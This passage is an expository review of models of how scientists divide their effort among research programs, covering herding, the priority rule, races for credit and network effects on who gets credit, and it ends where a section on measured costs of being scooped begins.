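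Strevens works out how many researchers a program should have by imagining a Superintendent who can assign scientists to programs but must rely on a best guess about the return functions. By this standard, a field has herded if the estimates available at the time did not justify putting so many people on the program it favored, whether or not that program turned out to be a dead end. Research funders are the nearest thing to a real Superintendent, since they try to draw people into neglected areas and influence where young researchers can find jobs through their grants. Strevens nevertheless calls the power of the US National Science Foundation "minuscule" by comparison.

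The definition of herding also allows for small errors. In the table's first case, 71 people work on method 1 under Priority when the best number is 58, but the field loses less than one percentage point, so it would be odd to call this herding in any worrying sense.

Strevens considers bias toward one kind of program as a possible cause of herding. His example is a "predictive program" that attracts a greater share of scientists than its merits warrant. Competition for credit limits this bias, because the average share of credit falls as more scientists join the program.

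An invented example shows how strongly competition for credit can limit herding. Suppose a hundred chemists have two equally good methods, only one of which can succeed, and each has at most a 0.3 chance of success, however many chemists use it. An even split is best and gives the field a 0.551 chance. Now suppose everyone overrates method 1 by half, putting its maximum chance at 0.45. If the chemists simply chose the method they thought more promising, all of them would use method 1, and the field's chance would fall to 0.298. If they competed for credit, 63 would use method 1 and 37 would use method 2, and the field's chance would be 0.540, which avoids nearly all of the loss.

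This brake cannot prevent all herding, though, because it takes effect only as a method becomes crowded. When the groups are equal in size, the average share looks 50% larger on method 1, so people move there until their numbers cancel the apparent advantage. Strevens says in a note that the brake may damp the bias, but that a greater proportion of scientists still join the favored program than is justified. If the chemists overrated method 1 by a factor of two, they would stop at 72 on method 1 and 28 on the other, and the field's chance of success would be 0.518.

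The priority rule does less to prevent herding in a small field. With ten chemists and the same two methods, the best split is five and five, but overrating method 1 by a quarter is enough to make all ten choose it. A chemist who switches to method 2 alone escapes only nine competitors, and ten chemists using the same method don't yet get in one another's way much.

Bias in how people award credit has the same effect as bias in their estimates. Suppose the chemists judge both methods correctly, but the profession gives 50% more credit for a success by method 1, perhaps because it admires that kind of work. The chemists will again divide 63 to 37. Better evidence about the methods would correct the mistaken estimates but wouldn't change this division, because each chemist is already right about which method offers more credit.

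The incentive to avoid crowded methods disappears in two cases described earlier: when a method needs a critical mass of people, and when the prize grows in proportion to the number of people using a method. Strevens rules out the first case by requiring that each additional person add less than the one before.

### Credit that goes to the better known

Strevens's model also assumes that the winner of the race gets the credit. Rubin and Schneider doubt that this happens automatically, because a community doesn't award prestige at a single moment. Individual scientists credit whomever they hear about first, and a reputation builds up from their separate choices. For example, James Sakoda devised computer models of residential segregation some twenty years before Thomas Schelling published his, and Sakoda's article came out one issue earlier in the same journal. But Schelling later wrote a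 widely read book on segregation, and scientists now call the model the Schelling model.

Rubin and Schneider simulated this in networks of a hundred scientists, where newcomers prefer to form links with people who already have many. Two scientists make the same discovery at once, and everyone else credits the one whose news reaches them by the shorter route. A scientist credited by two-thirds of the community gets the prestige. Older, better-connected scientists usually won. In some simulations, the scientists also chose between two programs, based partly on how often people from their own social group had recently received credit in each. A field that started at the best split of 70 and 30 then soon moved well away from it.

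Networks may not explain all of that movement. With the same return functions and no network, Priority with equal shares would move researchers to a split of 90 and 10. Rubin and Schneider's more general point still holds. How well the priority rule discourages crowding depends on the credit people expect, and someone with few connections may expect very little from a program full of famous rivals, however useful she would be there. She may go to a weaker program where colleagues would notice her work, and if many people do the same, that program becomes crowded.

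### A newcomer's choice

*Modeling herding behavior and its risks* (Weisberg 2013), a companion article in the special issue, groups Kitcher's and Strevens's models as the "marginal contribution/reward" approach. Weisberg suggests picturing the typical scientist in these models as someone just entering the field.

Newcomers might correct crowding onto one method even if nobody already using it ever switched. Suppose all hundred chemists in Kitcher's original example are on method 1 and too committed to change. A newcomer who wants credit will choose method 2, and so will the next 56, before method 1 becomes the better choice for anyone. If the field hires five people a year, it will take more than eleven years to hire those 57.

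The reward model assumes that each of those newcomers knows how crowded and how promising both methods are. *Modeling herding behavior and its risks* proposes relaxing this assumption by adding a communication network to the model, so that each scientist knows only part of what the others are doing.

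## 1986 to 2021: economists find that racing crowds the best problems

Three years before Kitcher's paper, the economists Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) concluded in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that rivals who race for a single prize choose projects that are too much alike. They wrote mainly about firms and patents, but they thought the race for priority in pure science works the same way and leads academics to "work on projects which are far too similar."

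Like Strevens, they assume that a second success adds nothing for society. They didn't rest their case on multiples. Running several projects at once is often sensible, and some of them will duplicate each other's successes, so the existence of multiples doesn't prove that there are too many. But a count of multiples understates how much effort people duplicate, because historians rarely record the groups that tried and failed.

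### Half the gain from being different

Suppose two laboratories work on the same problem. Each succeeds with probability p, and both succeed with probability s. Society needs at least one success, which has probability 2p − s. A laboratory wins the prize whenever it succeeds alone and half the time when both succeed, so its chance of winning is p − s/2.

Suppose one laboratory changes its approach in a way that lowers s by 0.1 and leaves p unchanged. Society's chance of a solution rises by 0.1, but the laboratory's chance of the prize rises by only 0.05. The other 0.05 goes to its rival, which is now more often the only one to succeed. If the change also lowers the laboratory's own chance of success by 0.07, society's chance of a solution still rises by 0.03, but the laboratory's chance of the prize falls by 0.02. The laboratory won't make the change, because it bears all of the 0.07 loss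 and gets only half of the 0.1 gain.

The gap can be large. Suppose both laboratories use the same approach, which has a 0.5 chance of working and works for both if it works for either. Society's chance of a solution is 0.5, and each laboratory's chance of the prize is 0.25. If one laboratory switched to an unrelated approach with a 0.3 chance of working, society's chance would rise to 0.65 and the rival's chance of the prize to 0.425, but the switching laboratory's chance would fall to 0.225, so it stays. It would gain by switching only if the new approach had better than a one in three chance of working, whereas society would gain if the chance were anything above zero.

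Dasgupta and Maskin prove more generally that two rivals in a winner-takes-all race choose projects that are too similar. They place projects along a line and assume that projects close together tend to succeed or fail together, and that projects further from the middle cost more or are less likely to work. In the version where a project either succeeds or fails, the result still holds if a sole winner gets more than twice what each rival gets when both succeed.

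The smaller the reward for a shared success, the weaker the bias. If there were no reward, a laboratory would care about p − s and would have exactly the same reasons as society to choose a different approach. Something like this can happen to firms, which may compete away their profits when they invent the same product. In *The road not taken*, Letina finds that fiercer competition among firms increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication, but also concludes that in a large class of models the market still invests too little in variety.

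Dasgupta and Maskin think racing also encourages researchers to take too much risk, which is a separate problem from choosing similar projects. In their example, one laboratory's result is equally likely to have any quality between 4 and 5. Its rival can choose a project with the same range or one whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 6. Suppose the laboratory with the better result earns that result's full value and the other earns nothing. Choosing the wider range then raises the rival's expected reward by 0.28 but society's expected benefit by only 0.22. The first laboratory's expected reward falls by the difference.

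### When being different is free

A year earlier, Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986) had studied a similar winner-takes-all race in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*. They found that neither the firms nor society preferred correlated projects as such. In their model, firms may take more or less risk than is best for society, depending on how lopsided the distribution of discovery dates is and how much the firms dislike risk.

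Dasgupta and Maskin trace the difference between the two papers to their own model's assumption that it is costly for a laboratory to choose a project different from its rival's. If moving away from the rival were free, a laboratory would do it even for half the gain. Firms and the planner would then both choose projects as far apart as possible.

The costly case seems more relevant to the division of cognitive labor. Kitcher's second method was less promising than the first, and it's hard to see why researchers would crowd onto one method if another were equally good and cost no more.

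A single owner of both laboratories would receive 2p − s and so would choose as society would. *If You Had One Shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles, 2025) starts from the related idea that independent experimenters may all herd toward the approach that looks most promising. Duke Fuqua's *The Case for Betting on Long Shots* reports one of the paper's comparisons, from Alzheimer's drug development in 2007 and 2008. Of 18 small firms that each started one project, eight (44 percent) aimed exclusively at beta-amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Pfizer aimed two of its six projects (33 percent) at it. The shares would have been equal if two of the small firms had chosen differently, so the example illustrates the idea but is poor evidence for it.

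Letina finds that merging rival firms reduces both duplication and the variety of projects, presumably because the merged firm runs fewer of them, so mergers are not an obvious remedy for crowding. Competing firms may also pursue too many research paths when they can pre-empt their rivals on particular ones, according to *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*.

### Two researchers and a hot problem

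So far, the rivals have chosen among approaches to one problem. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) consider how researchers choose among different problems, where solving one doesn't make the others worthless. They find that researchers crowd onto "hot" problems, those with the highest expected return for the effort. A problem can be hot because it is easy or because it is valuable.

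Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems. One researcher working alone solves a problem with probability p, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability q, which is less than 2p. If p = 0.5 and the two attempts are independent, q = 0.75.

Moving the second researcher from the less valuable problem to the hot one raises the chance of solving the hot problem by 0.25 but gives up a 0.5 chance of solving the other, so a planner should do it only if the hot problem is worth at least twice as much. In a race, the second researcher's chance of winning is 0.375 (half of 0.75) if she joins her colleague on the hot problem and 0.5 if she works alone on the other. She joins her colleague if the hot problem is worth at least 1.33 times as much.

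Between those two values, racing draws both researchers to the hot problem, although the field would gain if they split up. Suppose the hot problem is worth 1.5 and the other is worth 1. Two researchers on the hot problem produce 1.125 on average, and each expects 0.5625. If one switched, they would produce 1.25 between them, but the one who switched would expect only 0.5. A funder could correct this by adding slightly more than 0.0625, which is half the field's gain, to the expected reward for working on the neglected problem.

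With many researchers, people join each problem until the average share of its value is the same everywhere, while a planner would equalize the marginal contributions. Crowding arises because the average share exceeds the marginal contribution by a proportion that usually grows as more researchers join a problem. If the proportion were the same on every problem, researchers would overvalue all the problems equally and still divide themselves correctly. The proportion grows with crowding in the standard model of a patent race, where everyone working on a problem has the same constant chance of solving it at any moment. For one common family of distributions of problem values, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best allocation is worth at most about 20 percent more than the one the race produces.

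### Solving good problems too soon

That calculation leaves out what happens after somebody solves a problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani think this can cause much larger losses, for two reasons.

First, an unsolved problem keeps its value, so a planner is in less of a hurry to solve the best one. In their example, two researchers have two periods to work on a hot problem worth 3 and another worth 1. In each period, a researcher working alone has a 3/8 chance of solving a problem, and a pair has a 1/2 chance. In the second period, both work on the best problem still open. The first period has an expected value of 1.5 whether they start together on the hot problem or separately. But starting separately leaves better problems for later, which raises the expected value of the second period from 1.00 to 1.05, so the planner separates them. In a race, however, both start on the hot problem, because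 a researcher who started on the lesser one would expect 0.90 over the two periods, against 1.25 if she joined her colleague.

The other reason is that when someone solves a problem, everyone who was working on it has to switch to another. A newcomer to a crowded problem considers the burden of switching for herself but ignores that, if she wins, all her rivals must switch too.

In the long-run version of their model, where new problems keep arriving, these costs cancel out all the extra value of a good problem over a mediocre one. Suppose the least valuable problem that anyone works on is worth 1 and each move costs a researcher 0.1. A problem worth 3 then attracts 20 people. When one of them solves it, all 20 move, at a total cost of 2, and the net gain is 1, the same as for the least valuable problem. Lowering the cost of each move doesn't help, because at 0.05 the problem attracts 40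 people and the total is still 2.

Using published estimates of what patents are worth, Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate that the race achieves 28 percent of the value a planner could at one moving cost, and 17 percent as that cost approaches zero. They call these figures back-of-the-envelope, and there are reasons not to rely on them. In the long run, researchers solve equally valuable problems at the same rate in the race as under the planner, so the whole loss comes from moving costs. The lower figure also depends on crowds that grow without limit as the moving cost falls. In a field of 200 people, no crowd can exceed 200, so the loss would eventually shrink. If the moving cost were exactly zero, the race in this version of the model would be efficient, with everyone working on the best problem and then on the next best.

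Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that researchers crowd the best problems because nobody owns an unsolved problem. Patents and the priority rule both reward whoever solves it first, and anyone may work on it until then. If each problem had an owner who hired researchers, she would stop hiring when another researcher would add less value than their wage, and she would take into account that a good problem would still be valuable next year. They compare the present arrangement to traffic, where each driver takes the fast road and ignores the delay this causes to others.

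Stronger patents wouldn't fix this, since they reward solutions. Grants and prizes might fix it if they go to less profitable areas, as they have for drugs against rare diseases. But Hopenhayn and Squintani suspect that some prizes and the pressures of an academic career make the crowding worse by drawing people to a few high-profile breakthroughs.

Scientists can also neglect the future without racing one another. *Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler, 2011) models scientists who never duplicate a project and who all have the same information, which rules out an information cascade. They still cluster in established fields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that projects in an established field are worth 0.2 each, while the first project in a new field is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. If it goes well, ten later scientists can do projects there worth 1 each, and if it goes badly,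 they return to the old field. The eleven scientists would produce a total of 6 on average if the first one tried the new field, and 2.2 if they all stayed in the old one. But the first scientist's own project would be worth 0 on average in the new field and 0.2 in the old one, so nobody tries the new field.

Mandler finds that the citations a field's founder collects from later researchers sometimes solve this problem. But a new field has to succeed before anyone cites it, so the pursuit of citations can leave the problem in place. In other cases, it leads scientists to start too many new fields.

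### Alice, Bob and Carol

In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016), the biologist Carl Bergstrom and two colleagues drew on both the philosophers and the economists to model how scientists respond when a big new problem appears. In the model, each scientist chooses between joining the race to solve it and carrying on with everyday work.

In their example, three specialists in ancient languages might try to decipher symbols found in an Australian cave. Alice is renowned, Bob is in mid-career and Carol is just starting, and their ability and resources come to 10, 5 and 4. The prize is worth 20, but the racers give up everyday work worth 5 in total, which leaves 15. Each racer can expect a share of the 15 in proportion to their ability and resources, minus an entry cost of 4.

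If Alice and Bob race, Alice expects to gain 6 and Bob 1. Carol would expect to lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. But if Alice and Carol are already racing, Carol expects to gain 0.29 and Bob would expect to lose 0.05 by joining, so either pair is stable. Bergstrom and colleagues predict that Alice and Bob will race, because Bob would lose more than Carol by wrongly staying out, and Carol would lose more than Bob by wrongly entering. More generally, they predict that only those with the most ability and resources will work on a big problem.

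A race may attract too many scientists or too few. Someone deciding whether to join considers her own chance of winning, but the benefit to society depends on how much sooner the solution will arrive if she takes part. The prize may also be worth much less to the winner than the solution is to everyone else, and then some people stay out even though society would be better off if they joined.

Scientists usually publish partial results, which lets everyone start on the next stage. Bergstrom and colleagues show that this can delay the full solution, because researchers can leave after the easy part. In their example, Daniela and Elton, whose combined scores for ability and resources are 10 and 6, want to know how a bacterium spread from songbirds to ducks and geese. They must first sequence its genome, for a prize of 60 and an entry cost of 1, and then work out the biochemistry, for a prize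 of 30 and an entry cost of 6. Both enter the first stage, but Elton would expect to lose about 0.4 in the second, so Daniela works on it alone.

If only the complete answer earned credit, Elton would stay to the end. He and Daniela would secretly duplicate each other's work on the first stage, and the answer would take 2.31 units of time on average. With publication it takes 2.44, because Daniela finishes alone. If they published the first stage and Elton stayed for the second, it would take 1.88, so the delay comes entirely from his leaving.

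The effect in this example is small, and it is doubtful that secrecy leaves society better off. Bergstrom and colleagues give society's net benefit as 55.28 with secrecy and 51.03 with publication, but those figures don't seem to follow from the costs they list. The two scientists spend more time in total under secrecy, because Elton works until the end. By the listed costs, getting the answer slightly earlier would justify that extra time only if the answer were worth several times what they assume. Their claim that people may leave when they can publish in stages has better support. They cite a 2015 experiment by Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani in which more people took part when partial results were not disclosed.

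### Newer models of races

The most recent work mostly concerns how fast rivals go. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer 2026) lets each firm choose any distribution of possible discovery dates, with a cost that depends on the distribution, and proves that racing firms make their discoveries earlier than a planner would choose. This happens because a firm counts the whole prize as its gain from winning, while the planner counts only the time saved by not waiting for a rival's discovery. The result extends an older one, which Dasgupta and Maskin also found, that racers spend too much. Whitmeyer's model can't show whether firms' projects are too similar, because it treats their discovery dates as independent.

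Müller and Upmann (2026), in *Returns to Scale and Strategic Regimes in Innovation Races*, find that the timing of firms' investment depends on how their efforts combine. If one firm's research can substitute for another's, one firm invests early and the other has little reason to follow, but if their efforts complement each other strongly enough, they invest at the same time. Kitcher's results likewise changed when a method needed a critical mass.

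### The herd and the planner

Kitcher's egoists and the economists' racers behave in the same way. The conclusions differ because Kitcher compared the race with a community of truth-seekers who all choose the best bet, while the economists compared it with an ideal planner. The examples of the two laboratories and the two researchers show how both conclusions can be right.

| Who chooses | Moves a laboratory to the unrelated approach if its chance of working is above | Moves a researcher off the hot problem if it is worth less than |
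|---|---|---|
| People who take the best bet | 0.5 | the other problem |
| People racing for credit | 0.33 | 1.33 times the other |
| An ideal planner | 0 | 2 times the other |

In both columns, the racers fall between the planner and the people who take the best bet. When the hot problem is worth 1.2 times the other, the racers split between the two problems, as the planner would have them do, while people who take the best bet all work on the hot one. At 1.5 times, the racers all work on the hot one too, although the planner would still split them. When it is worth more than twice as much, the planner would also put everyone on it.

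Kitcher's first example is almost the same model as the simplest version of Hopenhayn and Squintani's. The arithmetic would be identical if his hundred chemists were choosing between two separate problems with values in the ratio of 5 to 3, instead of two methods with ceilings of 0.5 and 0.3. The 11 extra chemists on method 1 correspond to what Hopenhayn and Squintani call a bias toward hot problems, and the field loses about one percent of its chance of success because of them. The larger losses in the economists' model come from things Kitcher left out, such as approaches that fail together and what researchers lose by moving once a rival has won.

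The relevant comparison depends on what would replace the race. If researchers stopped competing for credit and each worked on whatever looked most promising, the field would lose the variety that Kitcher's egoists gave it. The economists' comparison is more useful to a funder who can pay people to work on neglected problems, because it shows how far the race falls short and which way to shift effort.

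## 2011 to 2021: what happens when researchers know less

Kitcher's chemists all know how many colleagues use each method and how a method's chance of success depends on that number. In 2011, Muldoon and Weisberg argued that real scientists seldom know either. They simulated scientists who choose projects using incomplete or mistaken information.

### Five hundred scientists who can't see far

The simulation has 500 scientists and two projects with the same maximum chance of success and the same payoff. One project is harder, meaning it needs more people to come close to that maximum. The scientists are placed at random on a 35 by 35 grid whose opposite edges join, so no one is at an edge. Distance on the grid represents how easily news travels between two scientists, and each scientist can see only colleagues within a certain radius.

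Each scientist starts on a random project. They then take turns in random order, ten turns each. On each turn, a scientist looks at what the colleagues they can see are working on and chooses the project they expect to reward them more. Rewards follow Marge, Strevens's imaginary scheme that rewards scientists for what they add to their project's chance of success.

With a radius of just over 24, every scientist sees all the others, and most work on the harder project, which can use more of them. As the radius shrinks, more of them choose the easier one. At 12 or less, most work on the easier project, and below 7 nobody works on the harder one.

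With a radius of 12, a scientist sees a little over a third of the grid and about 185 colleagues, more than most people could keep track of. With a radius of 7, she sees about 63. She treats the colleagues she can't see as if they didn't exist, so a crowded project looks understaffed to her.

Muldoon and Weisberg's return function is

K / (1 + e^(−rN))

where K is the project's maximum chance of success, N is the number of people on it, and r is how easy it is. Take r as 0.03 for the easier project and 0.02 for the harder one, the values they use in later runs. A scientist who sees 40 colleagues, all on the easier project, thinks that joining them would add 0.53 percent of the maximum chance, while starting on the harder project would add 0.50 percent. She joins them. If the other 459 scientists are out of sight but on the same project, she really adds less than a hundred-millionth of the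 maximum. All the others make the same mistake, so nobody leaves.

The printed formula oddly gives a project with no workers half its maximum chance of success, instead of zero. This doesn't affect choices under Marge, which depend only on how much each person adds to that chance. But it understates the harm of neglecting a project. The priority rule would also stop making sense, because a lone worker would be credited with more than half of the project's maximum chance.

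Scientists could try to make up for their limited knowledge by treating the colleagues they see as a sample of the whole field. Muldoon and Weisberg think real scientists probably do this, but doubt that it would help. A scientist mostly talks to people who work on similar things, so her sample is biased. She also needs actual numbers, not proportions, and she has no good way to learn how many people are in the field, since membership lists and conference attendance are poor guides.

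The point about numbers seems weaker than they suggest. By their formula, 208 of the 500 scientists should work on the easier project. If everyone had a fair sample but thought the field was half its true size, 218 would work on it. A biased sample is a more serious problem, but it wouldn't obviously cause crowding. A scientist surrounded by people on her own project will overestimate how many people work on it, which gives her a reason to leave it.

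### Scientists who disagree about the difficulty

Muldoon and Weisberg also question what a return function could represent. Phlogiston chemistry had zero real chance of explaining combustion, however many people worked on it, while the view that DNA carries heredity was correct, so its chance of success was one. Any probability in between must be someone's estimate, and scientists' estimates may differ. Even if they all think one project is more likely to succeed than another, they may disagree about how much more likely.

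To study the effect of such disagreement, Muldoon and Weisberg let every scientist see the whole field again but gave each one a personal estimate of how easy each project is. The estimates vary randomly around the true values, so they are right on average.

| Typical error in the estimates | Scientists on the wrong project, true values 0.02 and 0.03 | Scientists on the wrong project, true values 0.02 and 0.06 |
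|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1% | more than 2% |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | more than 4% |
| 0.02 | 7% | nearly 12% |

In the right-hand column, the easier project is twice as easy and the harder one is unchanged. The errors in the bottom row are very large. With a typical error of 0.02 around a true value of 0.02, about one scientist in six would think that adding people makes the harder project less likely to succeed, unless the program ruled out such estimates.

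In all of these runs, too many scientists choose the easier project. But with 50 scientists, about 17 percent wrongly choose the harder one, probably because random disagreement moves a field toward an even split. With true values of 0.02 and 0.03, the correct split of 500 scientists puts a minority on the easier project, so moving toward an even split adds people to it. The correct split of 50 scientists puts about 44 on the easier project, so moving toward an even split takes people away from it. Muldoon and Weisberg conclude that mistaken beliefs tend to draw scientists to the easier project, but that holds only in a large enough field.

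These percentages are the share of people on the wrong project, and the loss to the field is much smaller. If 7 percent of the 500 are on the wrong project, 243 people work on the easier one instead of 208. According to the printed formula, this lowers the two projects' combined chance of success by less than a tenth of one percent, because 500 people are far more than the projects need. This kind of disagreement does far less harm than poor visibility, which can leave a project with nobody on it.

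When Muldoon and Weisberg combined the two problems, with a typical error of 0.01, the results were worse than with either problem alone for radii between 24 and 9. The results improved for radii between 9 and 5. Seeing few colleagues led scientists to crowd onto the easier project, but some overestimated how easy the other project was and chose it instead. Muldoon and Weisberg rightly regard this improvement as luck.

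### Whether competing for credit makes it worse

All the runs they report use Marge, but in their conclusion they argue that the priority rule would do more damage. Credit-seekers already favor the project most likely to succeed, and poor visibility pushes people the same way, so the two together might leave nobody on the other project.

Kitcher's example of a hundred chemists offers a rough test. Method 1 has at most a 0.5 chance of success and method 2 at most 0.3, and only one of them can work. Suppose each chemist sees a fair sample of the field and mistakes it for the whole.

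| Chemists each one sees, herself included | On method 1 under Marge | Field's chance of success | On method 1 under the priority rule | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 0.736 | 66 | 0.727 |
| 50 | 60 | 0.735 | 76 | 0.698 |
| 25 | 72 | 0.712 | 96 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.497 | 100 | 0.497 |

Muldoon and Weisberg are right in this example. Under Marge, chemists who see only a quarter of the field still do nearly as well as they would with full information, while credit-seekers lose most of the benefit of competing. The first credit-seeker to switch to method 2 gains by escaping the crowd, so a chemist who underestimates the crowd also underestimates what she would gain by switching. Chemists motivated by the mission would do as well as those under Marge if they went wherever they thought they would add most to the field's chance of success, so knowing little about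 one another would hurt them less than it hurts credit-seekers.

Defenders of the priority rule can reply that even in the bottom row, credit-seekers do no worse than chemists who choose the best bet, who would all work on method 1 regardless of what they can see. In this example, ignorance can remove the benefit of competition, but it doesn't make competition harmful.

The other reply is that competition gives researchers a reason to find out who their rivals are. Someone who fears that another group will publish first would be foolish to assume she already knows of every rival. That may be true of direct rivals, but it is less clear that she would look as hard for colleagues working on a method she has never considered.

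If visibility is the problem, a field can improve it without changing its rewards. In the table, the field's chance rises from 0.550 to 0.698 when credit-seekers see 50 colleagues instead of 25, so it matters how much researchers in a field such as alignment know about each other's work. Muldoon and Weisberg are more pessimistic. They think science's rewards developed in communities small enough for people to know what everyone was doing, and no longer suit large modern fields.

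### Truth, credit, or both

Better information won't improve how researchers divide themselves among approaches if they want the wrong thing. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used an economic model to ask whether science does best when scientists want only truth, only credit, or both. According to PhilArchive's abstract of his 2018 paper, wanting both is best in many situations but not all. The desire for credit may make scientists work harder, but it may also direct their effort to the wrong research programs, according to UC Irvine's 2016 abstract of his talk *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science*.

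Kitcher's example can show how one incentive does both, though these numbers are invented and the model is simpler than a full economic one. Suppose solving the structure is worth 1, and each chemist could instead spend her time on something worth 0.005 to her. Chemists who care only that somebody solves it will join as long as they raise the field's chance of success by more than 0.005. Then 32 work on method 1, 22 work on method 2, and the other 46 do something else. The 54 have divided themselves perfectly between the two methods, but their chance of success is only 0.60.

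If the chemists want the credit, and winning it is also worth 1, all hundred join, because each can expect a share of about 0.007. They divide less well between the methods, 66 to 34, but their chance of success is 0.727. The average share is larger than what each person adds to the chance of success, so people join who would otherwise stay away, but too many of them also stay on method 1.

The additional 46 chemists together give up 0.23 and raise the chance of success by 0.13, so adding them is an improvement if society values the structure at more than about 1.8 times what a chemist does. That seems likely for something like DNA. If all hundred would have worked on the problem anyway, all that matters is how they divide between approaches, and the chemists who want only the truth do slightly better, at 0.736 against 0.727.

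Truth-seekers who think only of their own success needn't crowd onto one approach either, if they dislike risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* describes a 1996 model by Rueger in which risk-averse researchers divide their own time among several lines of research, much as a cautious investor buys shares in several companies. Kitcher ruled this out by having each chemist use only one method. Dividing one's time is more plausible for a theorist than for someone whose method requires years of training or an expensive laboratory.

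A mixture of motives can also protect the quality of the work, which these models take for granted. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard imagine three scientists. The first may want credit but never lets it affect how she tests a claim. The second cares about both truth and her career, and uses whatever methods her field accepts. The third wants only credit and will cut corners, or even cheat, when that helps her get it. In a field with reliable methods and careful referees, all three may behave alike. Where standards are weak or jobs are scarce, they behave differently, and even the second scientist does fewer replications and looks less hard for errors.

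Uygun Tunc and Pritchard allow that incentives may influence even the most scrupulous scientist's choice of topic. A field could therefore use credit to spread researchers across topics without relying on it to keep them honest.

### Who collects the credit

Credit can spread researchers across approaches only if they expect to receive it when they make a discovery first. In Rubin and Schneider's account, a discoverer may not receive credit, because people give it to whomever they hear about first.

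One of their examples is John von Neumann's famous 1932 argument, which seemed to prove that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a mistake in it, but almost nobody noticed. John Bell found the mistake again in 1964, by which time physicists had a theory of the kind von Neumann had seemed to rule out. People credited Bell because they had heard of him and not of Hermann, so nobody had to decide against her.

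Each of their simulated networks starts with four people who all know one another, and every newcomer forms four links. After two scientists make the same discovery, the program picks the others one by one in random order, and each adopts the opinion of the nearest person who already has one. If neither discoverer wins over two-thirds of the community, the contest is a tie.

The two-thirds threshold is arbitrary, though a three-fifths threshold gave similar results. A threshold of this kind is plausible, because once most people call something the Schelling model, anyone who wants to be understood will call it that too.

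In a thousand contests on each of a hundred networks, the oldest members usually won because they had the most links. In another version, one social group entered the field before another. When a member of each group made the same discovery, the one from the earlier group won 42.3 percent of the contests, lost 16.7 percent and tied the rest. The groups have equal ability in the model and nobody discriminates when awarding credit, so the difference comes entirely from how members are linked.

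This gap can close as older scientists retire. If the late group grows to half the field, the gap soon disappears and then reverses for a while, because the group's few early members have become well known to all the newcomers. If the late group stays at a tenth of the field and people strongly prefer links within their own group, the gap can last indefinitely.

When newcomers also chose between two programs, based partly on where their own group had recently won credit, groups tended to gather where they had been winning. The field drifted away from the best split between the programs. But the simulation is poor evidence of herding, because the results show only how far the field was from the best split, not whether the stronger or the weaker program had too many people.

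The printed formula for expected credit also can't be the whole rule. At the best split, it gives a newcomer an expected credit of at least 0.875 for joining the stronger program and at most 0.70 for joining the weaker one, however likely she is to win a contest. She would always choose the stronger program, so her group's record of winning credit would make no difference.

Rubin and Schneider worry that little-known scientists may leave programs full of famous rivals. This would be unfair to the scientists who left, but it might at first help the field. With full information, 66 of Kitcher's credit-seeking chemists choose method 1, when the best number is 55. If 11 little-known chemists left because they expected famous colleagues to get the credit, the field would reach its best split. About 22 would have to leave before the field's chance of success fell back to its starting level.

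### Labs that leave successors

Incentives shape a field partly by changing what researchers choose to do. *Cultural Evolution of Science* (2022) gives the example of a researcher who changes her work to get tenure. Incentives can also shape a field even if no one changes how they work. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor models a field in which each lab keeps to either safe or risky work, and the labs that earn the most credit train the people who found new labs.

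The model has a hundred labs, and about half start out doing safe work. A safe project succeeds 80 percent of the time and earns one unit of credit. A risky project succeeds less often but earns more, between 2 and 20 units depending on the run. Every risky lab has its own success rate. In a typical version, about a third of them never succeed, and the best succeed 18 percent of the time. In each round, O'Connor draws a sample of labs and closes the oldest. She then draws another sample, and the lab in it with the most credit founds a new lab of the same kind.

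The kind of lab that earns more on average doesn't necessarily take over the field. When a risky success is worth 10 units, risky and safe labs do equally well, although risky labs earn an average of only 0.5 per round and safe ones earn 0.8. The best risky labs earn 1.8, and because only labs near the top leave successors, their success matters more than the failures of the rest.

For the same reason, risky work spreads more often when competition is fiercer. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had suggested that hard competition for jobs makes science more cautious. His suggestion and O'Connor's result could both be true, since competition might make individual scientists more cautious while favoring the labs that take risks anyway. She also points out that her model leaves out the short time young researchers have to publish something to get a job, which probably favors safe work.

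Safe research gains the advantage when success at risky research is hard to pass on to students. An economist who models how households bargain can teach a student to build the next such model, but a student of Einstein can't count on repeating what he did. O'Connor therefore varies the chance that a student's lab inherits the success rate of the risky lab she came from. Successful risky labs produce many generations of successful labs if students always inherit that rate. But if they rarely do, they have to draw a new rate, which is usually low, and safe labs tend to take over.

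So a field can lose its less conventional approaches even if it rewards them generously. The priority rule may give one researcher a good reason to leave the crowd, and she may win the prize. But if her students can't repeat her success, the next generation will mostly come from the labs she left. Larger prizes help less in this case than they would if researchers were unwilling to take the risk. Approaches that can be taught are less likely to be lost, even if they are unpopular.

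O'Connor offers the model as an account of how science could become more conservative, but it doesn't show that this has happened in any actual field. In *Modelling Scientific Communities* (2023), her survey of such models, she argues that most of them are best used alongside empirical work. In her model, unlike Kitcher's model of two methods, the credit for a success doesn't shrink as more labs do the same kind of work, so either the safe or the risky labs eventually take over completely.

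Scientists who can choose how much risk to take may not get the balance right either. In *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, Heesen models a choice among projects that differ in impact, chance of success and speed, and finds that scientists who maximize credit don't form particularly effective communities. O'Connor mentions a related problem that Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman identified: everyone may prefer to leave risky experiments to others. A scientist who wants only the truth can do this as easily as one who wants credit, because she learns the result whoever runs the experiment.

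## What has been measured: the cost of being scooped and where rivals gather

Many models of research races assume that whoever finishes second gets nothing. This is hard to check, because a group that loses a race often drops the project without leaving any record of it. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) studied a field where the losers' projects are recorded.

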